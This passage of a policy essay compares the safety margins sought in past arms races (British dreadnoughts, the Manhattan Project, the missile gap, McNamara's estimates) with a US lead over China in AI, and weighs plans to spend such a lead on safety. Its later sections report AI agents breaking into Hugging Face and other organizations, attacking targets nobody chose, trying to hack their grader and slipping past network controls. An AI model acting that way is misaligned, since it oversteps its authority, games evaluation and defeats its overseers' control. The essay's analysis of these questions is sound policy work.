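In Richardson's terms, this reading gives China a large *h* and an *l* close to zero. China would then move at about the same pace whether the United States held back or built a margin, so the United States could keep whatever lead it built. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China reacts to American behavior, *l* is larger and a margin is harder to hold. So people who favor a large margin have a stronger case if they believe China is already going as fast as it can. They weaken that case if they also say that American strength will lead China to speed up.

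Even if Chinese leaders never think about American intentions, Chinese companies follow the lead of American companies. DeepSeek's R1, for example, used an approach to reasoning that OpenAI's o1 had shown to work four months earlier. Arbel and Tokson conclude that when a front-runner speeds up, it often causes its competitors to speed up too. If America slowed down, China would therefore probably slow down as well, but not stop. American companies could weaken this link by keeping more of their work secret, but Chinese planners would then know less about American AI and have more reason to assume the worst.

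## Evidence from past arms races

Earlier arms races offer some evidence on whether a rival speeds up in response to a safety margin. Historians also now know what weapons the rivals in those races had, so they can check the estimates that led governments to seek a margin.

### Britain's naval margins

In 1889 the British Parliament paid for 10 new battleships and dozens of smaller warships. The government also adopted the *two-power standard*, under which the Royal Navy had to be at least as strong as the next two navies combined, then those of France and Russia. Battleships took several years to build, in shipyards that foreigners could watch, so the Admiralty, which ran the navy, knew roughly how many each rival had. It was less sure which countries would fight together, and the standard covered the possibility that France and Russia would join forces.

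The two countries did become allies in the early 1890s, but they never fought Britain together. They also kept building battleships, and over the next few years they built about as many in total as Britain. Britain responded in 1894 with a second, more expensive program.

By 1909 Britain's main rival was Germany, and both countries were building dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship that made older ones obsolete. The Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up construction. German shipyards had begun work on some ships before the Reichstag voted the money, and the arms maker Krupp had expanded its capacity to make guns and turrets. Some warnings came from H. H. Mulliner, who ran a British company that made naval guns and stood to gain from a larger navy. The Admiralty expected Germany to have 17 dreadnoughts, counting battlecruisers, by the spring of 1912, and thought 21 were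 possible. When that spring came, Germany had nine and Britain had about 15.

In 1909 the British Admiralty asked for six new ships, and ministers who wanted to save money offered four. After a public outcry, the government ordered eight. In 1912 Winston Churchill, by then the Admiralty's political head, announced that it had adopted a margin of 60 percent over Germany in dreadnoughts. He promised to build two ships for every one that Germany added to its existing plans.

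Germany added three battleships to its plans that year but did not try to match Britain's fleet. In 1913 Admiral Tirpitz, who had built up the German fleet, said he could accept a ratio of 16 to 10 in Britain's favor, and Germany put more of its money into the army. When war began in August 1914, by a common count Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 18, a British margin of 61 percent.

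Premise 4 held in this case, since Britain built a margin and Germany accepted a smaller navy. But Germany bordered France and Russia and needed a large army more than a large navy. A rival without those demands on its resources might have kept building ships.

Churchill, one of the ministers who had wanted four ships, wrote in his memoir *The World Crisis* that Germany had built no secret dreadnoughts and that he had been right about the numbers for 1912. But he credited the minister who had insisted on more ships, given the war that followed. Britain had bought the extra ships because of a false estimate and later needed them for a different reason.

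### The wartime atomic project

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939, a letter signed by Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs. Nobody in Washington knew how far the Germans had got. In the worst plausible case, Hitler would have the bomb first and win the war with it. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project to build the bomb before he did.

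The German army had concluded by 1942 that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and its scientists continued a small reactor program. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and no working reactor. Germany did not speed up in response to the American project because it did not know how far the Americans had come.

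The decision to start the Manhattan Project still looks reasonable. Even a small chance of a German bomb would have justified a great deal of spending, and the officials who approved the project could not rule one out. That reason was gone by the end of 1944, but the project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb effort, and almost everyone else stayed. In August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered, the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. A project that is only a precaution against uncertainty should shrink as the uncertainty does, but by 1944 the bomb had acquired other purposes.

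The Soviet Union, then an American ally, did respond. Its spies had followed the Manhattan Project, and Stalin made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority after Hiroshima. The first Soviet test took place in August 1949. Earlier that year, the CIA had thought the most probable date was the middle of 1953. American officials underestimated the Soviet program less than a decade after they had feared a German one that was not close to producing a bomb.

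The four years of American nuclear monopoly are also evidence about premise 2. The Soviet Union was about as far behind as a state can be in the most important weapon of the time, yet it kept control of Eastern Europe and caught up. This counts against the claim that a state that falls behind stays behind. However, the United States had few bombs in those years, and a large Soviet army faced Western Europe. A government that could deploy many copies of a decisive AI system at once might gain much more from a monopoly.

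### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter wrote in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by doing what he could to make the world believe that the first Soviet missile program was larger than it was.

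In September 1961, after a year of satellite photography, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. Later evidence suggests there were four.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he had not realized during the campaign that there were two estimates of the nuclear balance, one from the Air Force and one from the CIA. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, had the more alarming estimate. McNamara found that the United States was actually ahead of the Soviet Union.

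The American build-up went forward anyway. Eisenhower's administration had started the two main programs, the Minuteman missile in underground silos and the Polaris missile on submarines, and Kennedy's enlarged them. By 1967, according to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers.

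### McNamara's insurance

McNamara gave that speech in San Francisco on September 18, 1967. He said the United States had to be able to absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's society, which he called *assured destruction*. Planners working out the force this required had to make conservative assumptions about both an enemy's capabilities and its intentions. He said security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case, and having the ability to cope with it".

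He described what this rule had led to in a part of the speech that the most widely circulated short version omits. He said that in 1961 the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles but had the industry to build many more within a few years. He had no evidence that it planned to, but he could not be certain that it would not, so the United States had to insure itself by building up its Minuteman and Polaris forces. As a result, he said, the United States had more warheads than the Soviet Union and more than it needed.

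He then admitted, while still defense secretary, that the United States would not have needed to build such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He thought the decision was justified by what officials knew in 1961. But he added that the American build-up must have affected Soviet plans, because a build-up on either side triggers a reaction from the other, whatever the two governments intend. He called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", according to the University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*, a summary of the full transcript.

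The United States kept a large safety margin. Its forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. By McNamara's figures, 400 delivered weapons would have destroyed over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Some of the excess was there so that enough weapons would survive a first strike and get past Soviet defenses.

The timing in McNamara's account is puzzling, because better information about Soviet strength arrived early enough to change the American program. By September 1961, satellites had shown how few missiles the Soviet Union had, and most of the American ones had not yet been built. The program changed little because planners were by then worried about what the Soviet Union might build next, which satellites could not show. Some of Kennedy's advisers later recalled a political reason as well: McNamara thought Congwould not accept many fewer than 1,000 Minuteman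 missiles. If they were right, some of the margin he later described as insurance was there to satisfy Congress.

### Threats greater than expected

By the mid-1960s, McNamara's staff were also preparing for Soviet forces worse than any in the intelligence estimates. *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), his memorandum to President Johnson, describes one such case. The Soviet Union might deploy accurate missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at different targets, while also building a fairly sophisticated anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. The missiles could destroy many American weapons on the ground, and the ABM system could then stop some of the rest. McNamara did not think this likely, but it was within Soviet technical ability over the next ten years.

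His response was restrained. He wanted to keep developing Poseidon, a new submarine missile, at a total development cost of about $1.1 billion, and to develop devices to help American warheads get through Soviet defenses. He turned down a full ABM system and a new bomber. The armed services had proposed programs costing $50.5 billion over five years. He recommended $27.3 billion, little more than half, even though his rule was to plan for the worst plausible case. He could ask for less because he was protecting a specific ability, retaliating after a first strike, and because he funded development first and postponed most decisions about deployment.

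His argument with the generals over missile defense came to a head at Johnson's meeting with them in Austin a year later. According to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966*, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for a system to protect 25 American cities at a cost of $10 billion over ten years. The Soviet Union was building defenses around Moscow, and Wheeler did not know whether it wanted parity or superiority. He thought an American system might save 30 to 50 million lives in a nuclear war.

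McNamara agreed that the United States would be better off if the Soviet Union did not react, but called that "inconceivable". His reasoning went as follows:

1. With the system in place and no Soviet reaction, an American first strike would kill 70 million Soviet citizens, and the Soviet reply would kill only 15 million Americans.
2. Soviet planners could not accept this, so they would add missiles until they could again kill about 80 million Americans.
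3. The United States would then have to expand both its defenses and its offensive forces.
4. After two decades, each side would have spent $30 billion to $40 billion and be no better off than before.

Wheeler replied that nobody could predict the Soviet reaction with confidence, that reacting would use up Soviet resources, and that Soviet planners would seriously doubt whether their warheads would get through. General Harold Johnson added that the Soviets could afford only so much. McNamara answered that an Air Force study and a national intelligence estimate had both found that the Soviet Union would have to react.

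McNamara's best evidence was the American response to the defenses around Moscow. The United States had responded with Poseidon and other ways of getting through them, and he told the meeting that it had overreacted. General John McConnell of the Air Force drew a different lesson from the same reaction. He thought the Soviet effort was not wholly wasted, since it had forced the United States to spend heavily.

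Johnson chose a compromise. In the 1967 speech, McNamara argued against a heavy system aimed at the Soviet Union and then announced a light one aimed at China. A newspaper editorial, *The Wrong Race* (1967), quoted his warning that "pressures will develop to expand it". The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defenses in 1972, so nobody found out whether the spiral McNamara predicted would have followed.

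### Forecasts that were too low

Seven years after McNamara's speech, Wohlstetter tested the belief that American planners always exaggerated the Soviet threat. He collected long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the defense secretaries' annual statements and compared them with the numbers the Soviet Union had deployed by the forecast dates. He excluded short-term forecasts that mainly covered launchers already under construction. That left 51 forecasts made between 1962 and 1971, each giving a range.

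| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Midpoint too high | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

The midpoint of the range was too high in only two of 51 cases, and the Soviet force ended up larger than the top of the range in 42. The secretaries had told Congress that the top of their range was higher than the highest figure in the national intelligence estimates, so it was about as close as they came to publishing a worst plausible case for Soviet numbers. The errors were even larger when measured by the expected increase in Soviet forces beyond what was already visible. The actual increase in ICBMs was on average three times the midpoint of the forecast.

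McNamara's planning papers also underestimated the Soviet missile force. In the 1965 memorandum, he projected 500 to 800 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1970 and saw no grounds for a higher figure. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* gives the Soviet total in 1968 as 858. In the 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he raised the intelligence agencies' estimate for fiscal year 1968 from 514–582 launchers to 600–700, but there were already 720 by October 1967. Even Wheeler, who was arguing for more weapons, told the Austin meeting that the Soviet Union might have at most 1,100 ICBMs by 1971, which was also too low.

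Wohlstetter blamed the missile gap, arguing that after such a public overestimate, officials overcorrected and made estimates that were far too low. Many also assumed that Soviet leaders shared an American theory that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack. When Soviet construction paused, perhaps because of bad weather, officials took it as a sign that the program was ending. He also pointed out that even during the missile gap, American forecasters had badly underestimated the number of shorter-range Soviet missiles aimed at Europe.

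The 51 forecasts are weaker evidence than 51 independent ones would be, because two defense secretaries made them all, repeating one mistake year after year about a single Soviet build-up. The forecasts also covered numbers of launchers and aircraft, whereas some of the most alarming scenarios were about accuracy and multiple warheads. The Soviet Union first deployed a missile with multiple independently aimed warheads in 1974, nine years after McNamara's memorandum, and it never built the large missile defense that was also part of his worst case.

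By then the United States was starting to overestimate Soviet forces again. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, examines the period that followed. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year, and some intelligence projections gave it as many as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, when it actually had about 6,400. Many Americans believed that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. Podvig's summary on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated those missiles and that this "window of vulnerability" never existed.

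American estimates were far too high around 1960, too low for most of the following decade, and too high again by the late 1970s. A planner could not have corrected them with a fixed allowance because the direction of the error kept changing, and an allowance based on the most recent error would usually have made the next one worse.

The underestimates did little visible harm. Soviet ICBMs exceeded the forecasts by about half, but the United States could retaliate throughout, mainly because its missile submarines were so hard to find. A state that can reliably retaliate can be badly wrong about its rival's numbers and still be safe. The evidence can therefore support the conclusion that a large safety margin was justified, because the estimates were so poor, or that it was unnecessary, because retaliation was secure.

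### Whether the Soviet Union was reacting

Wohlstetter developed a second objection to McNamara's theory in *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974). Planners who overestimate a threat may not build more, because a government's response depends on whether it thinks the effort will be worth the cost. McNamara himself had refused to defend American cities because he expected the Soviet Union to add enough missiles to defeat the system. In the 1950s, by contrast, a low estimate of the threat had encouraged spending. The United States spent heavily on air defenses partly because it thought Soviet ICBMs would not arrive until the late 1960s.

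The fact hardest to reconcile with the action-reaction theory is that the Soviet Union kept building after the United States stopped adding launchers. The American force grew until 1967, when it reached the 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched missiles that McNamara had recommended in his 1965 memorandum, and then stayed at that size. The number of Soviet ICBM launchers more than doubled in the year to October 1967 and kept rising afterwards. McNamara at first said the American advantage of 3 or 4 to 1 would last for the foreseeable future. As the Soviet program sped up, he promised only a "substantial" advantage, according to the newspaper report *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*. The 1972 arms agreement froze both ICBM forces at their existing levels, including launchers under construction. NATO (1973) gives these levels as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet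 Union. Harold Brown, a later defense secretary, complained in 1979 that the Soviets kept building whether America built or cut.

Defenders of the theory can reply that the Soviet Union reacted late. It had been humiliated in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when it was far behind, and it needed several years to design missiles and dig silos. A country that aims at a share of its rival's level, as in the simple model above, will keep building for some time after the rival stops. But a delayed reaction does not easily explain why the Soviet Union kept building until it had 54 percent more ICBMs than the United States. Soviet planners also had to consider a much larger American bomber force, British and French nuclear weapons, and China, so they might have wanted that many missiles for defensive reasons, or they might have wanted superiority. National Security Archive (2021), a collection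 of declassified documents, concludes that neither superpower wanted to be inferior and both sought an advantage.

American restraint was also less complete than it looks from the launcher count. The United States kept 1,054 ICBMs but put three warheads on many of them, and by the mid-1970s the force carried about 2,200 warheads. Whether the two countries were racing depends a good deal on the measure used. A Soviet planner who counted warheads would have seen no pause, but Wohlstetter, who preferred other measures, was right that American spending on strategic forces had fallen since the early 1960s.

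Wohlstetter's articles set off a long argument in the journal *Foreign Policy*. The argument influenced policymakers for decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, answered that the United States should try restraint for a time and see whether the Soviet Union followed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that favors modernizing the nuclear arsenal, sides with Wohlstetter and complains that the action-reaction account has gone largely unchallenged since the 1960s because few people know the history.

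The dispute matters for the argument about margins. If the Soviet Union was always going to build 1,600 missiles, the early American build-up protected the country against a real threat, and McNamara was wrong to think that better information would have made it unnecessary. If the Soviet Union built them because of the American force, McNamara's insurance helped to cause the threat it was meant to protect against. The timing is consistent with both explanations, and missile counts cannot show which is correct.

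### Statistical tests

Economists and political scientists have tried to settle the question with data from many countries. Richardson found that his equations fitted the military budgets of the European alliances from 1909 to 1913 almost perfectly. But he had only four yearly changes, and almost any steadily accelerating growth would have fitted the equations equally well.

Paul Dunne and Ron Smith reviewed the later work in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007) and found little general support for the idea that rivals arm in response to each other. India and Pakistan, two hostile neighbors that watch each other's forces closely, come closest to the pattern. For most other pairs, the estimated reactions are weak or change when researchers use different years or methods.

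These results are evidence against an inevitable spiral, but they do not show that rivals ignore each other. Most of the studies use total military spending, which also pays for pensions, barracks and wars with other countries. American military spending rose sharply in the late 1960s because of the Vietnam War, while spending on nuclear forces fell. A country may also respond to a rival with a different weapon, a threat or an alliance. The United States, for example, responded to Soviet defenses with the Poseidon missile. A study of total spending would miss most of this.

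Researchers have also tested whether arms races lead to war. Michael Wallace (1979) looked at 99 serious disputes involving great powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. But Wallace had counted each world war as many separate wars between pairs of countries. When Paul Diehl (1983) combined them and measured build-ups differently, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that arms races cause wars, because countries that expect a war have reason to arm for it.

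### Sufficiency and the margin of safety

When asked in January 1969 whether he wanted nuclear superiority or parity, President Richard Nixon said he preferred the word "sufficiency". His administration defined sufficiency by four tests. The United States had to be able to retaliate after a surprise attack and to defend itself against small or accidental attacks. The Soviet Union had to have no incentive to strike first in a crisis and no ability to do far more damage than it would suffer.

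In August 1980, Ronald Reagan gave a campaign speech to veterans about restoring America's "margin of safety". He believed the Soviet Union had used the 1970s to get ahead. As president, he said in 1982 that the Soviets had a definite margin of superiority.

Sufficiency depends on what a country's forces have to do. Once they can do it, the country doesn't have to add missiles when its rival does, which is why Nixon could sign an agreement that left the Soviet Union with more missiles than the United States. Reagan's margin of safety depended on the gap between the two sides, so every Soviet increase called for an American one. His formula also didn't specify how large the gap should be. Nixon's was vague too, since officials could disagree about when a test had been met. His deputy defense secretary, David Packard, reportedly joked that "sufficiency" was a good word for speeches and meant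 nothing more.

Reagan raised military spending sharply, but the Soviet response did not closely follow Richardson's equations. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976, so the threat that had justified the American increase was smaller than it seemed. Soviet spending did not clearly speed up afterwards either. The Soviet leadership did become more frightened, and in 1981 the KGB started a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. A study of budgets would have found no reaction in those years and would have missed the most dangerous one available, which was fear of an American first strike.

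### What carries over to AI

The people who produced missile estimates often had something to gain from them, and the same is true of AI. The British gun maker and the US Air Force both gave warnings that helped their own programs. American AI companies that warn about China also want the US government to restrict their Chinese competitors. Rivals may also exaggerate or hide their capabilities. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to gain influence, and an AI company that wants customers has a similar reason to exaggerate its test scores. A government planning a surprise would hide what it had.

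Weapons were much easier to count than AI models are. Wohlstetter could score old forecasts because missile silos are distinct objects that satellites had photographed. Satellites can also photograph data centers, but not the models inside them. Some AI forecasts are still specific enough to score, such as the Institute for Progress's date for a Chinese equivalent of Claude Mythos. Recording how such forecasts turn out would let planners measure the spread of errors, which they now have to guess.

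The United States also had warning when the Soviet Union built missiles. American analysts expected a Soviet silo to take about a year and a half to finish once construction started, and a missile submarine took about two and a half years. The estimated American lead in AI is around six months. If a Chinese company made a breakthrough, it could put the new model to use long before the United States could build a data center in response. So a government that waits for firm evidence before reacting runs a greater risk with AI than it did with missiles, which is a reason to hold some margin in advance.

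Secure retaliation is the most important difference between the nuclear arms race and an AI race. During the Cold War, a submarine at sea protected its country whether the enemy had 800 missiles or 1,600, which limited the harm from misjudging the enemy's arsenal. An AI system that is six months behind gives no comparable guarantee against a better one. Nuclear deterrence still protects both countries' survival as long as AI cannot defeat it, but it protects their computer networks and economies much less.

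## A lead as time to make AI safe

Some people want a lead because it would give a country time for safety work. They argue that only a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down without falling behind when its systems prove dangerous. If they are right, loss of control, which has so far counted as a drawback of seeking a margin, becomes a reason to seek one, and premise 5 is much easier to defend.

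### Aschenbrenner's plan

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this kind of lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people. His argument has six steps:

1. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years with the technological gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in 1991, when the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours.
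2. China can compete, because it builds power plants faster than the United States and can steal American methods. Americans should therefore assume that they will face an all-out Chinese effort.
3. Once AI systems do most AI research, progress could become so fast that developers lose control. They might have to stop for six months at a critical moment, or spend much of their computing power on safety.
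4. A treaty could not provide this time, because either side could break it with a secret crash program and win.
5. Only a lead can provide it. With a lead of two months, the United States would have no room for safety work. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead.
6. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it should offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology and rules for its safety. In return it would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

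Step 2 is worst-case planning, since Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know what China's leaders intend. Steps 1 and 5 are hard to combine. He thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if progress is fast enough. In that case, a leader takes a serious military risk with every month it gives up. A country two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still be eighteen months ahead. The United States is about six months ahead by most estimates, so the same pause would use up its whole lead.

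### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to start slowing AI development now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

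He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models are capable enough to deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can study how such behavior arises. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them one or two more years before models reached critical levels of capability.

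Under his plan, each company would give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Their governments would then try to reach an agreement with China.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. He therefore wants to protect the lead while using some of it to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chip exports, stronger defenses against model theft, and measures against distillation. All three would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

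### How much time a lead can pay for

The American lead is shorter than the time these plans require. In a second essay in November, Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). At best, that lead would cover the lower end of the year or two he hopes for.

Others think safety needs far longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, more than any American lead could provide. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown with China. He would rely on a lead only if China refused and seemed determined to race, in which case he would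 have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

The time available also depends on what China does when America slows down. Since Chinese companies follow American ones, suppose China slows by a share *f* of any American slowdown. A lead of *L* months can then pay for a slowdown of

*L*/(1 − *f*) months.

If the United States leads by eight months and China does not respond, the United States can lose eight months before China draws level. If China loses half a month for every month the United States loses, the United States can lose sixteen.

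Nobody has measured *f*, but ChinaTalk considers how two kinds of slowdown would affect China. If the United States limited how much computing power companies could use, or how far they could automate research, it would lose some of its lead but probably not all. If American companies tested new models for longer before releasing them, the gap between the best American and Chinese models might not change much, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for models to copy. The second policy would make releases safer without slowing development inside the companies, so it would do little to prevent accidents like the one in July, which involved unreleased models.

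Better security would increase *L* because Chinese companies could copy less, but it would also reduce *f* because they would depend less on American work.

### Four conditions

Even a long lead makes AI safer only if four things are true:

- The leader knows that it is ahead, and roughly by how much.
- It is willing to spend the lead on safety.
- It has no close competitor at home.
- It did not take on more danger in gaining the lead than the extra time removes.

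The first condition is hard to reconcile with keeping a lead as protection against error, because months spent making AI safe are no longer available as a margin. The less Washington knows about Chinese AI, the stronger the case for holding on to the lead rather than using it up.

Companies know how good their own unreleased models are, but outside analysts don't. The economics writer Noah Smith points out in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that Anthropic finished training its first Mythos model in January 2026 but released nothing from it until April. A comparison by release date leaves out those three months. Because Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly, ChinaTalk adds about two months to the usual estimate of the American lead. However, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. If he is right, a company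 could not be sure of its position even against rivals in the same city.

### A country's lead and a company's lead

A country may have a lead, but its companies decide when to stop training a model. Suppose the best American company is eight months ahead of the best Chinese one and one month ahead of a second American company. If the leader stops for three months, its domestic rival catches up after one month and builds the dangerous system, when the United States is still seven months ahead of China. The leader has lost its position and delayed the danger by only one month. If both American companies stop for three months, they delay the danger by three months and the national lead falls to five months.

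The real gaps are similar. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so he calls a six-week delay "very substantial". Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was delaying training of its next model.

A national lead therefore gives time for safety only if American companies slow down together. They could agree to this, but Amodei notes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The government could also impose the same limits on all of them. President Trump has opposed a slowdown, and Kumari quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". As long as the government takes that view, even a long lead over China will not give time for safety work.

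### What the pauses of 2026 show

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models. It had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This applies Aschenbrenner's reasoning to a company. Since American companies are so closely matched, Anthropic could almost always conclude that it lacks such a lead.

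Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work later that year, with competitors close behind them.

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training by trial and error of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training exercises | Several weeks |
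| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | Until it had more safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's followed its discovery that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the November delay, which was meant to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what its developers want).

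These decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes any slowdown impossible. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. The company may delay the training run again if it is not satisfied in January.

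But the companies may have given up little progress. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly low. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve its successors. If it kept to this rule throughout a period of rapid progress, the group expects that AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which by the same estimate would delay that point by about two months. These figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs, but they suggest that a pause can be much longer than the delay it causes.

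Withholding a release costs a company sales without necessarily slowing its research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that by holding back Mythos from February to June, Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That was a commercial sacrifice, but Anthropic could use Mythos internally during those months, so it gave up much less of its lead in developing AI. The same applies to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, unless OpenAI also stopped using the model internally.

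Outsiders also cannot check some of these claims. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the November training run. The company had already told investors in an October filing that it was delaying the run by more than a month. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Still, a company about to sell shares has reasons besides safety to look careful.

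None of these pauses put the American lead over China at risk, because they lasted weeks and China was about six months behind. They cannot show whether a company would stop for half a year, or whether the US government would let it if a Chinese company were about to catch up. The pauses are also weak evidence that extra time makes AI safer. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, and on September 20 one of its agents got past the company's network controls and contacted an outside chatbot, so a few weeks of work had evidently not solved the problem.

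### Whether gaining the lead adds more danger

A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival, and the two affect the time available for safety work differently. Suppose the United States, at its present pace, could build a dangerous system in 36 months, and China in 42. If American developers stop just short of building it, they have six months for safety work before China can build one.

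Now suppose the United States speeds up and reaches that point in 24 months, while China, by copying American methods, reaches it in 36. The lead doubles to twelve months, but the time before China can build the system falls from 42 months to 36. If the United States instead kept its pace and used chip controls to delay China until month 48, it would have the same twelve-month lead and more time overall.

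One reply, based on Amodei's point about 2023, is that safety researchers may learn more in a month with a nearly dangerous model than in a month without one. In the example, speeding up allows more useful safety work overall only if a month with such a model is worth more than two months without one. That seems possible, but the leader would also have to spend all twelve months on safety, and the record of 2026 gives little reason to expect that.

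Companies face a similar problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that a leading company can do more to raise safety standards across the industry, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws other companies into a race for superintelligence as well as a competition over safety, and that this does more harm than good if the resulting safety standards are too low.

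Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. But a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if its developers lost control. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, because rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene. In theory, such fast growth is also when loss of control is most likely, and a race adds pressure to finish before adequate controls exist. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they link this danger to that of a rival gaining a decisive advantage but do not show which is greater.

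Supporters of racing could reply that superintelligence will be less decisive than their critics assume, but then losing the race also matters less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later wrote with Rendall on the risks of an AI race, made this objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), where they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They also argue that racing makes safety research less likely to prevent a catastrophe, and that cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of the same benefits at much lower risk.

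Despite the two objections, a moderate lead might be worth having. AI might improve gradually enough for developers to keep control of it and still give a country that is a year ahead a large advantage in cyberattack or weapons research. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general advantage in technology without racing to superintelligence, so their objection applies much more to a crash program than to chip controls.

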